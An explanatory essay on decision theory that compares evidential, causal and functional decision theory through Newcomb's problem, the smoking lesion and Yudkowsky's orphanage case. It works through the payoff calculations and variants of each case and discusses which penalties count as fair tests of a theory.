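# Predictors that penalise an algorithm's output: the orphanage case and related tests of decision theories

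## Newcomb's problem and the rules of choice it separates

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when she is unsure what her options will lead to. The usual advice is to take the option with the highest expected value. To calculate an option's expected value, she should put a number on how much she wants each possible outcome, multiply it by the probability of that outcome if she takes that option, and add up the results. Decision theorists mostly agree on this much, but they disagree about how to interpret "if she takes that option", which has more than one reasonable reading.

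The readings give the same answer in everyday choices but different answers in thought experiments about a predictor, an imagined being, often called Omega, that forecasts what the agent will decide and acts on the forecast. In some of these stories Omega hands out money. In others it works out what the agent's way of deciding will lead her to choose and punishes her for it, for instance by bombing an orphanage. Philosophers use such cases as counterexamples to various rules of choice. All of them are variants of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about two boxes.

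### The two boxes

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both ("two-boxing") or only the opaque box ("one-boxing"). A predictor called Omega has already predicted her choice. If it predicted one-boxing, it put the million in the opaque box, and if it predicted two-boxing, it left that box empty. It then went away. The agent knows all this and knows Omega is seldom wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) put its accuracy at 99% in *Functional Decision Theory*.

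| | Omega predicted one-boxing | Omega predicted two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The philosopher David Lewis, a committed two-boxer, noted in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) that the prediction need not come before the choice. He held that the important condition is that nothing the agent does now affects whether she gets her million, and that an early prediction is just one good way to ensure this. Flipping a coin to outwit Omega doesn't help. Newcomb had the predictor leave the box empty for anyone who tried it, and in *Newcomb's Problem*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, Omega can simply predict the coin.

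### Acts, algorithms and outputs

The agent's act is a physical event that happens once, such as her hand closing on one box at a certain place and time. Her decision algorithm is the procedure by which she decides, viewed as a function from inputs (what she sees, remembers and wants) to choices. The output is the choice this function returns for a given input, wherever and whenever anything computes it, so the same output can occur in several places.

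Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, illustrated this with an agent that is a computer program with source code S, input X and output Y. If S returns Y on input X, then every other program that calls S with that input also receives Y, as does any program that calls a differently written routine that always returns the same output as S. By choosing Y, the agent determines what happens in all these programs.

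A predictor can exploit this by running the algorithm ahead of time. Lewis called simulation the prime example of a predictive process. The predictor makes a replica of the agent, puts it in a replica of her predicament, and watches what it does. The replica could be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a pattern of bits in a computer, or beads on an abacus. Omega could also analyse the algorithm without running it, as a programmer can often tell what a short piece of code will return by reading it. Yudkowsky and Soares also allow for predictions made with a mental model or notes on scratch paper.

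None of this requires the agent to influence Omega or a signal to travel back in time. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor's model of her to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both display 7336 when given 6288 + 1048, though neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares call two processes subjunctively dependent when their results agree because both compute the same function. What it takes for two processes to compute the same function is harder to specify than this example makes it seem. Correlation alone is not enough for subjunctive dependence. If both calculators happen to be pink, that is a coincidence, and buying a green one instead would not have changed the colour of the other.

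If the predictor is imperfect, the link between its prediction and the agent's choice is weaker but still exists. Similarly, the display of a calculator that occasionally malfunctions is still good evidence of what another calculator shows for the same sum.

### Three readings of "if"

Write V for the value of the outcome, E for expected value and *a* for an option. The three main theories then differ only in what they ask the agent to suppose when she considers *a*:

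- Evidential decision theory (EDT): choose the *a* that maximises E[V | Act = *a*].
- Causal decision theory (CDT): choose the *a* that maximises E[V | do(Act = *a*)].
- Functional decision theory (FDT): choose the *a* that maximises E[V | do(Output = *a*)].

The upright bar in the EDT formula means "given that". The agent supposes she has learned that she did *a*, revises her other beliefs accordingly, and asks how good the news would be. She cannot condition on an act she gives probability zero, so an EDT agent who is certain she will two-box cannot evaluate one-boxing.

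In the CDT formula, "do" stands for an intervention, an idea Yudkowsky and Soares take from Judea Pearl's work on causation. The agent sets the act to *a* in her model of the world and recalculates only what lies causally downstream of it. Everything else stays the same, including whatever Omega put in the box. CDT was developed in response to Newcomb's problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Robert Stalnaker proposed the basic idea in a 1972 letter to Lewis as a way to reconcile expected value with two-boxing, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper published a developed version in 1978. Several formulations have appeared since, and they all recommend taking both boxes.

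Like CDT, FDT uses an intervention, but it intervenes on the output of the agent's decision algorithm instead of on her act. The agent sets that output to *a* and recalculates everything that depends on it, including her act and any accurate prediction of that act. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) show how close this is to CDT in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*. Let K be the facts that an agent's choice does not influence. CDT weights each possible K by its plain probability, Pr(K), whereas EDT weights it by Pr(K | A), its probability given the act. FDT uses the same equation as CDT but counts different facts as part of K. The contents of the opaque box belong to K under CDT but not under FDT, because the prediction depends on the output of the agent's procedure.

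To evaluate two-boxing, an FDT agent whose algorithm in fact returns "one-box" has to suppose that it returns something else. But the algorithm's output on a given input is a matter of logic, just as 6288 + 1048 = 7336 is. Such a supposition is called a logical counterfactual, and nobody has a satisfactory general account of how to reason with one. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this gap. Their formula works when someone supplies a diagram of what depends on the algorithm's output, and they call deriving that diagram from evidence perhaps the theory's largest open problem.

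FDT belongs to a family of theories, logical decision theory (LDT), on which an agent should choose as if she were settling her algorithm's output everywhere it is computed. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) sets out FDT's forerunner, timeless decision theory (TDT), which adds the outputs of abstract computations to ordinary causal diagrams. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), which grew out of Dai's proposal, the agent picks the best policy, a complete rule for what to do on every input she might receive, without first updating her beliefs on the input she actually got. These differences don't affect her choice in Newcomb's problem, because she sees nothing that bears on the prediction before she chooses.

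### Working the sums

Under EDT, with a predictor that is 99% accurate, the million is there with probability 0.99 given that the agent one-boxes and 0.01 given that she two-boxes.

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

She takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for one-boxing in their EDT calculation, which looks like a slip, since they give the correct $990,000 for FDT.)

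FDT gives the same two totals but calculates them differently, so an agent who follows it also one-boxes. In her model, the prediction changes with her output. The chance of a full box is 0.99 if she sets her output to "one-box" and 0.01 if she sets it to "two-box".

An FDT agent who knows her own theory is almost sure that she will one-box, and so about 99% sure that the million is in front of her. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that she still has no reason to take the other $1,000 as well. For her to two-box, her algorithm would have to return "two-box" on this input, and a good predictor of that algorithm would then have left out the million, so she never compares taking one box with taking two while the million remains there.

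That is exactly the comparison a CDT agent makes. Let *q* be her credence, or degree of belief, that the opaque box is full. Her act has no influence on the contents, so *q* is the same whichever option she considers:

- One box: *q* × $1,000,000.
- Both boxes: *q* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *q*) × $1,000 = *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

Two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead whatever the value of *q*. If she thinks the box is as likely to be full as empty, she compares $500,000 for one-boxing with $501,000 for two-boxing. If she is 99% confident of the million, she compares $990,000 with $991,000. A CDT agent who understands her own reasoning will realise that Omega has very probably foreseen it, so her *q* should be about 0.01 and she should expect to leave with $11,000 on average. She still two-boxes, because she calculates that one-boxing would give her $10,000 on average.

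Omega doesn't have to be anywhere near this good for the theories to disagree. Let *p* be its accuracy, the same for one-boxers and two-boxers. For EDT and FDT, one-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth (1 − *p*) × $1,001,000 + *p* × $1,000, which simplifies to $1,001,000 − *p* × $1,000,000. One-boxing comes out ahead when

2,000,000*p* > 1,001,000, that is, when *p* > 0.5005.

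At 51% accuracy, for example, one-boxing is worth $510,000 and two-boxing $491,000. Lewis showed more generally that one-boxing is worth more when the predictor's accuracy exceeds (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the value of the small prize divided by the value of the large one. If the accuracy differs between one-boxers and two-boxers, the average of the two figures must exceed this threshold. With *r* = 0.001, the threshold is again 0.5005, barely better than a coin toss. Increasing the visible prize to $500,000 raises it to 0.75.

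For FDT to recommend taking one box, the predictor's accuracy must also come from something that tracks the agent's algorithm, which the accuracy figure alone does not show. EDT has no such requirement, so the two theories can disagree in other cases even though both recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

### The smoking lesion

The standard case for distinguishing them is the smoking lesion, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Brian Skyrms. In an imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer, but an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it a fatal lung cancer. Of people without the lesion, 1% get the cancer. An agent must decide whether to smoke without knowing whether she has the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000.

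If nearly all smokers have the lesion, the numbers are the same as in Newcomb's problem. An EDT agent has about a 99% chance of escaping the cancer given that she refrains, and about a 1% chance given that she smokes. Refraining has an expected value of $990,000 and smoking $11,000, so she refrains. But refraining does nothing for her health, because she either has the lesion or doesn't. She has given up a pleasure to avoid receiving bad news. For a CDT agent, the probability of cancer, *c*, is the same either way, so smoking is worth (1 − *c*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. That is $1,000 more than refraining, so she smokes.

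The FDT agent also smokes, unlike the EDT agent. The lesion contains no model of her and computes nothing about her choice, so her diagram has an arrow from her algorithm's output to her act but none from the output to the cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares's full version is slightly more complicated because the lesion changes what the agent wants, and therefore which algorithm she is running. She cannot tell whether she is the version who enjoys smoking. But supposing a different output does not change the probability of the lesion, so smoking still has the higher expected utility.

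In his original paper, Nozick challenged one-boxers to show that a predictor really differs from a lesion. Yudkowsky answers with a test that a causal decision theorist can accept. He asks whether a CDT agent would bind herself in advance. Before Omega makes its prediction, she would commit to one-boxing, because the commitment causes Omega to fill the box. She has no comparable reason to bind herself against smoking, because no commitment of hers will remove a lesion. (Yudkowsky's version uses chewing gum and throat abscesses, because real smoking does cause cancer.) The test shows that the two problems differ in structure, but not that one-boxing is right once the prediction is over. A CDT agent who made no commitment will still take both boxes.

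The lesion case is weaker evidence against EDT than its fame suggests. Some defenders of EDT reply that the lesion has to cause smoking through a craving, and that an agent who notices the craving already has the bad news. She learns nothing more from smoking, so EDT lets her smoke. This "tickle defence" has a drawback for one-boxers, since its proponents generally think it leads EDT to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the case is unfair to EDT, because in a population of EDT agents nobody would smoke and the correlation that deters them would not exist. They even recommend that philosophers drop the example.

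In one example, an agent chooses between $1 and $100, with a tiny chance that a cosmic ray flips her choice, in which case she must pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. Suppose she is nearly certain that she will take the $1. If she follows EDT, she treats taking the $100 as evidence that a ray has struck her, which would leave her $900 down, so she takes the $1. CDT and FDT agents take the $100. The example depends on the agent starting out with an odd belief about herself, but it shows that an EDT agent takes into account every correlation between her act and the world, including those she can't use to get a better outcome.

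Lewis accused EDT of endorsing the ostrich's approach of avoiding bad news rather than doing anything about it. Isaacs and Levinstein think the charge is sound, but that one-boxing in Newcomb's problem cannot prove it, because FDT also one-boxes, and it doesn't favour acts just because they would be good news.

### Dominance and riches

The main argument for two-boxing, the dominance argument, does not depend on how accurate Omega is. If the opaque box is full, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 and taking only the opaque box yields $1,000,000. If it is empty, taking both yields $1,000 and taking only the opaque box yields nothing. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 in each case, and the choice cannot affect which case holds, so the agent should two-box.

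The dominance argument works only if the choice doesn't affect which case holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a student who doesn't study because he reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail. He overlooks that studying changes his chance of passing. A CDT agent can say that her choice, by contrast, doesn't change what is in the boxes. FDT's defenders agree but deny that this settles the matter. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that holding the prediction fixed while the choice varies is like imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the true sum remains 7336. On their view, the dominance argument restates CDT's method of imagining alternative choices and gives that method no independent support. A causal decision theorist can fairly answer that FDT's method needs support as well.

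One-boxers also ask, more bluntly, why two-boxers aren't rich if they are so smart. Over many rounds at 99% accuracy, one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000. In the blog post *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Yudkowsky adds that you shouldn't call yourself more rational than someone if all you envy is their choice and you were free to make it too. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, replied that two-boxers never had a million to turn down, because the opaque box was already empty when they chose. In his view, Omega had reserved the riches for people it expected to choose irrationally. He did not think this reply would persuade one-boxers who started from a different idea of rational choice, and he called the result a standoff.

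## The orphanage case and how each theory answers it

The orphanage case uses the same sort of predictor as Newcomb's problem, but here the predictor may kill children, whereas the worst outcome in Newcomb's problem is that the agent gets nothing. In *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament*, Yudkowsky (2016) described an LDT agent and a CDT agent who come across a $20 bill in the street. Two days earlier, Omega worked out what the LDT algorithm outputs in this situation and bombed an orphanage if the output was to pick up the bill. The LDT agent leaves the bill alone. The CDT agent picks it up, laughs that Omega is already gone, and chides the LDT agent for ignoring money that any passer-by could have had.

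Everyone would agree that the CDT agent does no harm in this original version. Omega looked only at the LDT algorithm, whose output is to leave the bill, so the orphanage survives and the CDT agent gains $20. Yudkowsky wrote the case to defend LDT. Wei Dai had imagined 99 LDT agents and one CDT agent in a tournament of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, games in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The LDT agents cooperate because their choices are linked, while the CDT agent defects against all of them and comes out ahead. Yudkowsky replied that someone can make LDT look bad in much the same way by setting a bomb to go off depending on its output.

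The story tests CDT only if Omega predicts the choice of whoever is looking at the bill, whatever theory she follows.

### The payoffs

Let X be the tempting act, *g* the agent's gain from it, and *K* how bad the bombing is on her own scale of value. Omega predicts correctly with probability *p* whichever choice she makes, and it has already bombed the orphanage if it predicted X.

| | Omega predicted X (orphanage bombed) | Omega predicted she would refrain (orphanage standing) |
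|---|---|---|
| She does X | *g* − *K* | *g* |
| She refrains | −*K* | 0 |

*K* depends on how much she cares about the children. If she doesn't care at all, *K* is zero and she does X under every theory. Decision theory doesn't require her to be selfish, though. In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Yudkowsky counts other people's happiness as part of winning for an agent who values it.

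Under CDT, let *q* be her credence that Omega has bombed the orphanage. Her act can't influence that, so *q* is the same in both sums:

- X: *g* − *qK*.
- Refrain: −*qK*.

X is better by *g* at any credence, so she does X.

Under FDT, the prediction varies with her output. If she sets the output to X, the chance of a bombing is *p*, and if she sets it to "refrain", the chance is 1 − *p*:

- X: *g* − *pK*.
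- Refrain: −(1 − *p*)*K*.

Refraining is better when −(1 − *p*)*K* > *g* − *pK*, which simplifies to

(2*p* − 1)*K* > *g*.

If *g* = 1,000, *K* = 1,000,000 and *p* = 0.99, an FDT agent values X at 1,000 − 990,000 = −989,000 and refraining at −10,000, so she refrains. A CDT agent who knows her own reasoning will put *q* at about 0.99. She also values X at −989,000, but she values refraining at −990,000, so she does X.

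EDT gives the same totals as FDT here, provided the agent doesn't start out certain of her choice, because refraining is very good evidence that the orphanage is standing. The two theories differ when the prediction is based on something that merely correlates with the agent's choice. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* discusses an example from the philosopher William MacAskill in which the predictor relies on whether the agent is Scottish or English. In that case, FDT gives the same answer as CDT.

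The inequality is equivalent to *p* > (1 + *g*/*K*)/2, the threshold Lewis found for Newcomb's problem. With a $20 bill and a *K* of a million, Omega needs to be right only 50.001% of the time for an FDT agent to leave the money. But even at 99% accuracy, she does X if the gain exceeds 980,000, although she cares about the children as much as before. If Omega is only guessing, with *p* = 0.5, she does X for any gain.

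A predictor may also make one kind of mistake more often than the other. Suppose it bombs the orphanage with probability *a* when the agent does X and with probability *b* when she refrains. An FDT agent then refrains when (*a* − *b*)*K* > *g*. If Omega bombs 90% of the time when she does X and 60% of the time when she refrains, she still refrains from taking $1,000, because 0.3 × 1,000,000 is far more than 1,000. If it bombs 99% of the time either way, she has no reason to refrain, because refraining doesn't make the bombing less likely.

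### Newcomb's problem with a million subtracted

These numbers are Newcomb's problem again. Two-boxing corresponds to X and one-boxing to refraining, and every payoff is lower by exactly $1,000,000.

| Choice and prediction | Newcomb's problem | Orphanage case |
|---|---|---|
| One box / refrain, correctly predicted | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Both boxes / X, wrongly predicted | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |
| One box / refrain, wrongly predicted | 0 | −1,000,000 |
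| Both boxes / X, correctly predicted | 1,000 | −999,000 |

The expected values drop by the same amount, from $990,000 to −$10,000 for refraining and from $11,000 to −$989,000 for X.

Subtracting the same amount from the value of every outcome can't change what any of the three theories recommends. All three maximise expected value and differ only in the probabilities they use. In each theory those probabilities sum to 1, so if every outcome is worse by *K*, every option's expected value falls by *K* and the options stay in the same order. Anyone who takes both boxes but leaves the bill, or takes one box but picks up the bill, therefore isn't following any of the three, unless she sees some further difference between the outcomes.

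Many people may still be tempted to answer the two cases differently. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar mismatch. A driver rescues a traveller from the desert only if she predicts that the traveller will pay her $1,000 in town. This has the same structure as a Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent, yet some philosophers would pay the driver and take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that this is due to the vivid picture of dying in the desert or the moral overtones of betraying a rescuer, and they conclude that intuitions this sensitive to framing aren't very trustworthy. By that standard, a defender of FDT shouldn't put much weight on the horror of the orphanage either.

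### What the bombing adds

Lewis replied that the opaque box was already empty when two-boxers chose. The corresponding reply here is that the orphanage was already destroyed. This reply is just as good, but the penalty makes it somewhat less comfortable to give.

Adam Elga's comic dialogue *Newcomb University* uses electric shocks to similar effect. An expert in shock avoidance keeps putting fingers into special sockets and getting shocked. Children, animals and freshmen, whom the expert regards as mostly irrational, leave the sockets alone and stay safe. The expert has even been doing the same with some sockets one floor up that turned out to be ordinary. It's a good joke at CDT's expense, but a causal decision theorist can give exactly the same reply she gives to Newcomb's problem.

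The fact that the victims are third parties matters less than it seems to. In Newcomb's problem the two-boxer herself loses out because of how she chooses, whereas here the victims are children who never picked a decision theory. That gives the agent good reason to care a lot about the bombing, but *K* already measures how much she cares, so she shouldn't count the children again because they are third parties.

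The orphanage case also brings in feelings that have nothing to do with prediction. An agent might leave the bill because she finds it disgusting to profit from anything connected with a massacre. If avoiding that disgust is worth more to her than $20, she leaves the bill even if she follows CDT, so the case no longer separates the theories.

Giving the gain to somebody else is one way to remove the disgust. Suppose X is pulling a drowning man out of a river, and Omega has already bombed an orphanage with thirty children inside if it predicted that the agent would pull him out. If only deaths count and Omega's accuracy is still 99%, then *g* is one life, *K* is thirty, and (2*p* − 1)*K* is 29.4. An FDT agent lets the man drown, while a CDT agent pulls him out. It is much less obvious here that the CDT agent is wrong, although only the labels and the amounts have changed.

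### The argument against CDT

An opponent of CDT could set out the argument from the orphanage case like this:

1. A CDT agent who understands the situation does X.
2. Omega is reliable, so it has very probably foreseen this and bombed the orphanage.
3. An agent with the same values who was going to refrain would very probably have found the orphanage standing.
4. Omega responds only to the choice it predicts, so this difference comes from what the two agents choose and not from how they reason.
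5. If a rule of choice predictably leaves people with far less of what they value than they would have had by choosing differently, in a situation where only their choices matter, it is the wrong rule.

It follows that CDT is wrong.

A causal decision theorist can accept the first three premises, and her main objection is to the fifth. The first premise is the calculation above, and the second follows from the description of Omega. The third compares two agents who start out in different circumstances, one near a ruin and one near a working orphanage, and she can grant that people like the second do better. The fourth is less certain because it assumes that Omega's rule treats everyone alike, but it seems true in this version.

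She will say that her act harms no one. By the time she sees the $20 bill, Omega has either killed the children or not, and taking the money doesn't change that. This is more than an excuse, because the same reasoning applies to the drowning man. If she leaves him in the river out of concern for the orphans, one more person dies and no orphan is better off. Omega did the bombing, and her only part in it was having a mind that Omega could read.

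She also doesn't have to think that rational agents always do best. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's theory in 2018, wrote that it is standard lore in decision theory that irrationality is sometimes an advantage. In one of his examples, Stormy considers blackmailing Donald over an indiscretion. Paying is better for Donald than exposure, and Stormy blackmails him because she knows that. If he were irrational and would expose her anyway, she would have left him alone. Anyone who thinks it is rational for Donald to pay already rejects the fifth premise.

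FDT's defenders answer that the claim "nobody is better off if she refrains" relies on the wrong counterfactual. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a CDT agent who leaves Newcomb's problem with $1,000 after facing a perfect predictor. Asked what would have happened if he had taken one box, he says he would have left with nothing. That could be true only if the perfect predictor had made a mistake on just this occasion. Likewise, a CDT agent holding the $20 bill thinks the orphanage would still be in ruins if she had left it, but if Omega is perfect, no agent who leaves the bill ever finds the orphanage in ruins.

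With a 99% accurate Omega, a CDT agent could refrain and still find the orphanage bombed, so the objection has to be about the probability she gives that outcome. It happens to one in a hundred agents who refrain. But when a CDT agent who expects to do X considers refraining, she gives it a probability of 0.99. She can defend this figure because she sees no reason why a hypothetical change in her action should alter her credence about a building down the road. However, she then values refraining at −990,000, far below what agents who refrain can expect, and she has to explain why their experience isn't evidence about her own options. She says they were lucky in their circumstances before they chose, whereas an FDT agent regards those circumstances as depending on the choice.

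As in Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent would want to bind herself in advance. The day before Omega makes its prediction, she expects −989,000 if she stays as she is and −10,000 if she binds herself to refrain, so she should be willing to pay up to 979,000 to do so. Once Omega has acted, she should be willing to pay up to 1,000 to get out of the commitment, even though she has learned nothing surprising and her values are the same. Yudkowsky and Soares note that some causal decision theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept this sort of inconsistency over time as rational. They themselves doubt that a theory can be the right account of rational choice if it advises people to stop using it as soon as possible.

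The inconsistency is a real problem for CDT, but it isn't a contradiction, because a commitment can save the orphanage only if it is made before the prediction. A causal decision theorist can therefore see two different decisions where her critics see one plan that she keeps abandoning. Whether to accept the fifth premise depends on which description seems right. The bombing doesn't help settle this, because the same argument could be made with an empty box in its place.

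### What Omega penalises

So far Omega has penalised the agent's output on the input in front of her. It could instead penalise her output on another input. For instance, it might have bombed the orphanage if it predicted that she would keep any lost wallet she found. Or it might penalise the algorithm itself, whatever it outputs. The post *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* mentions a law under which the government tortures everyone who thinks FDT is right.

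When she is looking at the $20 bill, the theories disagree only if the penalty is for what she does with the bill:

| What brings the penalty | CDT agent | FDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Omega predicts she will pick up this bill | Picks it up | Leaves it if (2*p* − 1)*K* > *g* |
| Omega predicts she would keep a lost wallet | Picks up the bill | Picks up the bill |
| Omega finds that she follows a certain theory | Picks up the bill | Picks up the bill |

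In the wallet case, an FDT agent can pick up the bill and would still hand in a wallet if she found one, because her algorithm can return a different output for each. Penalties like this become much more awkward when the other situation may never arise, or when she can already see what Omega has done. In the last row, her output makes no difference to the bombing. She compares *g* − *K* with −*K* if Omega has bombed the orphanage and *g* with 0 if it hasn't, exactly as a CDT agent does. A penalty of this kind is probably not a fair test of any theory, since Omega can single out whichever theory it likes.

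Yudkowsky's original $20 case mixes a penalty for an output with a penalty for an algorithm, because Omega names one algorithm and then looks at what it outputs. The LDT agent sees this as a penalty for her choice about the bill, which she can avoid by leaving the bill alone, while the CDT agent sees it as a penalty that only somebody else can incur. The same physical act therefore has different consequences for the two of them, which is why Yudkowsky calls the contest unfair from an LDT agent's point of view. The CDT agent sees nothing unfair about it, because she thinks either of them could have taken the $20 and left the world otherwise the same. They can't both be right about what the LDT agent's options were, and deciding which of them is right requires settling how to read "if she picks it up".

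### The case reversed

Omega can also penalise people for refusing to do something terrible. Suppose someone hands the agent a gun and asks her to shoot an innocent man. If Omega predicted that she would refuse, it has already bombed an orphanage with thirty children inside. The table counts deaths.

| | Omega predicted she would shoot | Omega predicted she would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| She shoots | 1 | 31 |
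| She refuses | 0 | 30 |

A CDT agent refuses, because shooting adds one death whatever Omega has done. An FDT agent who cares only about the number of deaths shoots the man. With a 99% accurate Omega, she expects 1 + 0.01 × 30 = 1.3 deaths if her algorithm outputs "shoot" and 0.99 × 30 = 29.7 if it outputs "refuse". An EDT agent gets the same figures and also shoots.

The gun case is the orphanage case with new labels. Refusing is now X, the option that is better by a fixed amount whatever Omega has predicted, and every outcome includes one extra death. So nobody can use the $20 bill as an objection to CDT and then dismiss the gun as a different kind of problem. If the revulsion most of us feel at the CDT agent's behaviour in the orphanage case is evidence against CDT, revulsion at the FDT agent's behaviour in the gun case should be evidence against FDT.

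FDT's answer looks worse when the agent reflects on her beliefs. She knows that she follows FDT and will shoot, so she shoots an innocent man while 99% sure that Omega predicted it and that the children are already safe. Her defence is the same as in Newcomb's problem, where she leaves $1,000 behind while nearly certain of getting the million. She says the children are safe because her algorithm outputs "shoot", and that they would very probably be dead if it output anything else. Someone who finds this argument convincing when only money is at stake may well find it less convincing when it requires shooting an innocent man.

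FDT requires an agent to treat the choice like an ordinary one in which killing one person would save 29.4 others, but how much weight she gives each consequence depends on her values. Many people think it would be wrong to kill an innocent person even in the ordinary case, and an FDT agent who objects that strongly to killing with her own hands will refuse to shoot here too.

The verdicts also depend on Omega having a fixed rule, and they reverse if Omega targets people who would give in. Suppose Omega arranges for people to get the gun only if it predicts that they will shoot, and bombs the orphanage afterwards if they refuse. A CDT agent with the gun in her hand compares one death with thirty, and she shoots. An FDT agent refuses, because for her "shoot" means a 99% chance of getting the gun and so 0.99 expected deaths, while "refuse" means a 1% chance of getting it and so 0.3 expected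 deaths. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point with a blackmailer who threatens only people she predicts will pay, and who therefore leaves FDT agents alone.

Either theory allows someone to leave the bill and also refuse to shoot under Omega's original rule. An FDT agent can do both if she thinks killing is bad enough, and a CDT agent can if tainted money disgusts her enough. The drowning man is harder to handle by adjusting the agent's values. Few people would insist on rescuing one man over thirty children, so an FDT agent can't easily justify pulling him out by giving special weight to his rescue. A CDT agent can agree that thirty lives matter more than one and still pull him out, because she denies that leaving him in the river rescues anybody.

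## When a penalty is a fair test of a decision theory

The argument against CDT in the orphanage case relies on Omega responding only to the choice it predicts. Without that condition, anyone could refute any theory by imagining an Omega that penalises agents for using it.

Yudkowsky gives an example in which a parent faces two boxes, A with $1,000 and B with $2,000. A superintelligence will kill her three-year-old daughter unless she chooses by the rule of taking whichever box comes first in the alphabet. She can't save the girl by working out that she should take box A, because the superintelligence reads her thoughts and objects to her weighing consequences at all. Most human parents would probably fail. An agent that could rewrite its own code, such as an AI, could add an exception to its usual rule, so that between 7 and 8 a.m. on 3 July 2109 it chooses boxes alphabetically without calculating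 anything.

In a milder version, box A is opaque and holds a million dollars if Omega predicts that the agent will choose alphabetically. Alphabetical choosers get rich, but the alphabet is still not a sensible guide to action. Yudkowsky points out that the parent has an excellent reason to replace her decision algorithm, and he would think less of an algorithm that prevented her from doing so. So wanting a different algorithm isn't always a sign that yours is bad. A CDT agent who wants to bind herself before Omega makes its prediction could say that she is in the same position as the parent, and her critics have to explain how the two cases differ.

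The forum post *Problematic Problems for TDT* describes a case called Discrimination, which is unfair to TDT. Box A always holds $1,000. Box B holds nothing if Omega detects that the agent is running TDT, and $1 million otherwise. The agent's choice makes no difference to box B under any of the theories, so everyone takes both boxes. The TDT agent gets $1,000 and everyone else gets $1,001,000. She should still take the $1,000, since that is the most she can get, and the fact that she gets less than the others is no evidence against TDT.

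### Decision-determined problems

Yudkowsky excludes such cases by looking at a problem's mechanism, the full procedure that determines each agent's payoff. A problem is decision-determined if no step of the mechanism refers to anything about the agent except her choice in a decision she actually faces. Two agents who make the same choices then have the same prospects, however they reached those choices. The mechanism may include chance, so a problem in which Omega fills the box for 90% of one-boxers is still decision-determined.

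Past results can't show whether a problem meets this condition. Suppose vaccine B makes people with one genotype ill for a month and people with another ill for only a day, but the few who took it all happened to have the first genotype. Everyone who took vaccine A was ill for a week. Judging by these results, the outcome seems to depend only on the choice of vaccine, and B seems worse. But someone who knows all this and has the second genotype would be foolish to take A.

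| Problem | What the reward or penalty depends on | Decision-determined? |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | The predicted choice of boxes | Yes |
| Newcomb's problem with a penalty for tossing a coin | The predicted choice, and whether a coin settles it | No |
| Orphanage case | The predicted choice about the bill | Yes |
| Alphabetical boxes | The rule she chooses by | No |
| Discrimination | Whether she runs TDT | No |

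The second row is Nozick's original version, with its empty box for anyone who tosses a coin. Yudkowsky leaves that penalty out.

He also defines a narrower class, action-determined problems, whose mechanisms refer only to what the agent has actually done so far. No algorithm can outperform CDT on these. Newcomb's problem isn't one of them, because Omega fills the box before the agent has done anything.

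### The argument from fair losses

The case against CDT now looks like this:

1. A loss counts against a theory only if the payoff depends on the decision and not on how the agent reached it.
2. Newcomb's problem and the orphanage case meet this condition.
3. CDT agents foreseeably lose in both.
4. So these losses count against CDT.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the first premise gives only a necessary condition for a loss to count. A loss could meet that condition and still not count. The argument needs the stronger premise that a foreseeable loss counts whenever the payoff depends only on the decision. Almost everyone can accept the first premise because of cases like the alphabetical boxes, but causal decision theorists reject the stronger one.

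Yudkowsky adds two requirements that make it more plausible. The agent must do worse systematically, since a foolish gambler sometimes wins the lottery. She must also foresee this, since nobody can be blamed for an unforeseeable catastrophe. CDT agents meet both requirements in Newcomb's problem.

Yudkowsky's main support for the stronger premise is an argument about an imaginary agent called Gloria. In a decision-determined problem, each decision has an expected payoff that is the same for everybody who makes it. Gloria knows these payoffs and makes the decision with the highest one. In the orphanage case, she makes the same choice as an FDT agent. He argues that no agent can systematically outperform her on such problems, and that she never wants to bind herself in advance. A CDT agent who knew she would face one of these problems, but not which one, would want to turn herself into Gloria.

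Yudkowsky claims only that a CDT agent who faces a decision-determined problem will wish she were Gloria. A causal decision theorist can agree with this, and Yudkowsky does not say that he has shown CDT to be irrational.

### Whether the million was ever on offer

The philosopher James Joyce, a defender of CDT, imagined a conversation between a two-boxer called Rachel and a one-boxer called Irene, which Yudkowsky quotes at length. Irene asks whether Rachel wishes she were the type who leaves the $1,000 behind. Rachel says of course, because people of that type find $1 million waiting. But she still thinks anyone of either type should take the $1,000, so although she wishes she had Irene's options, she disapproves of Irene's choice.

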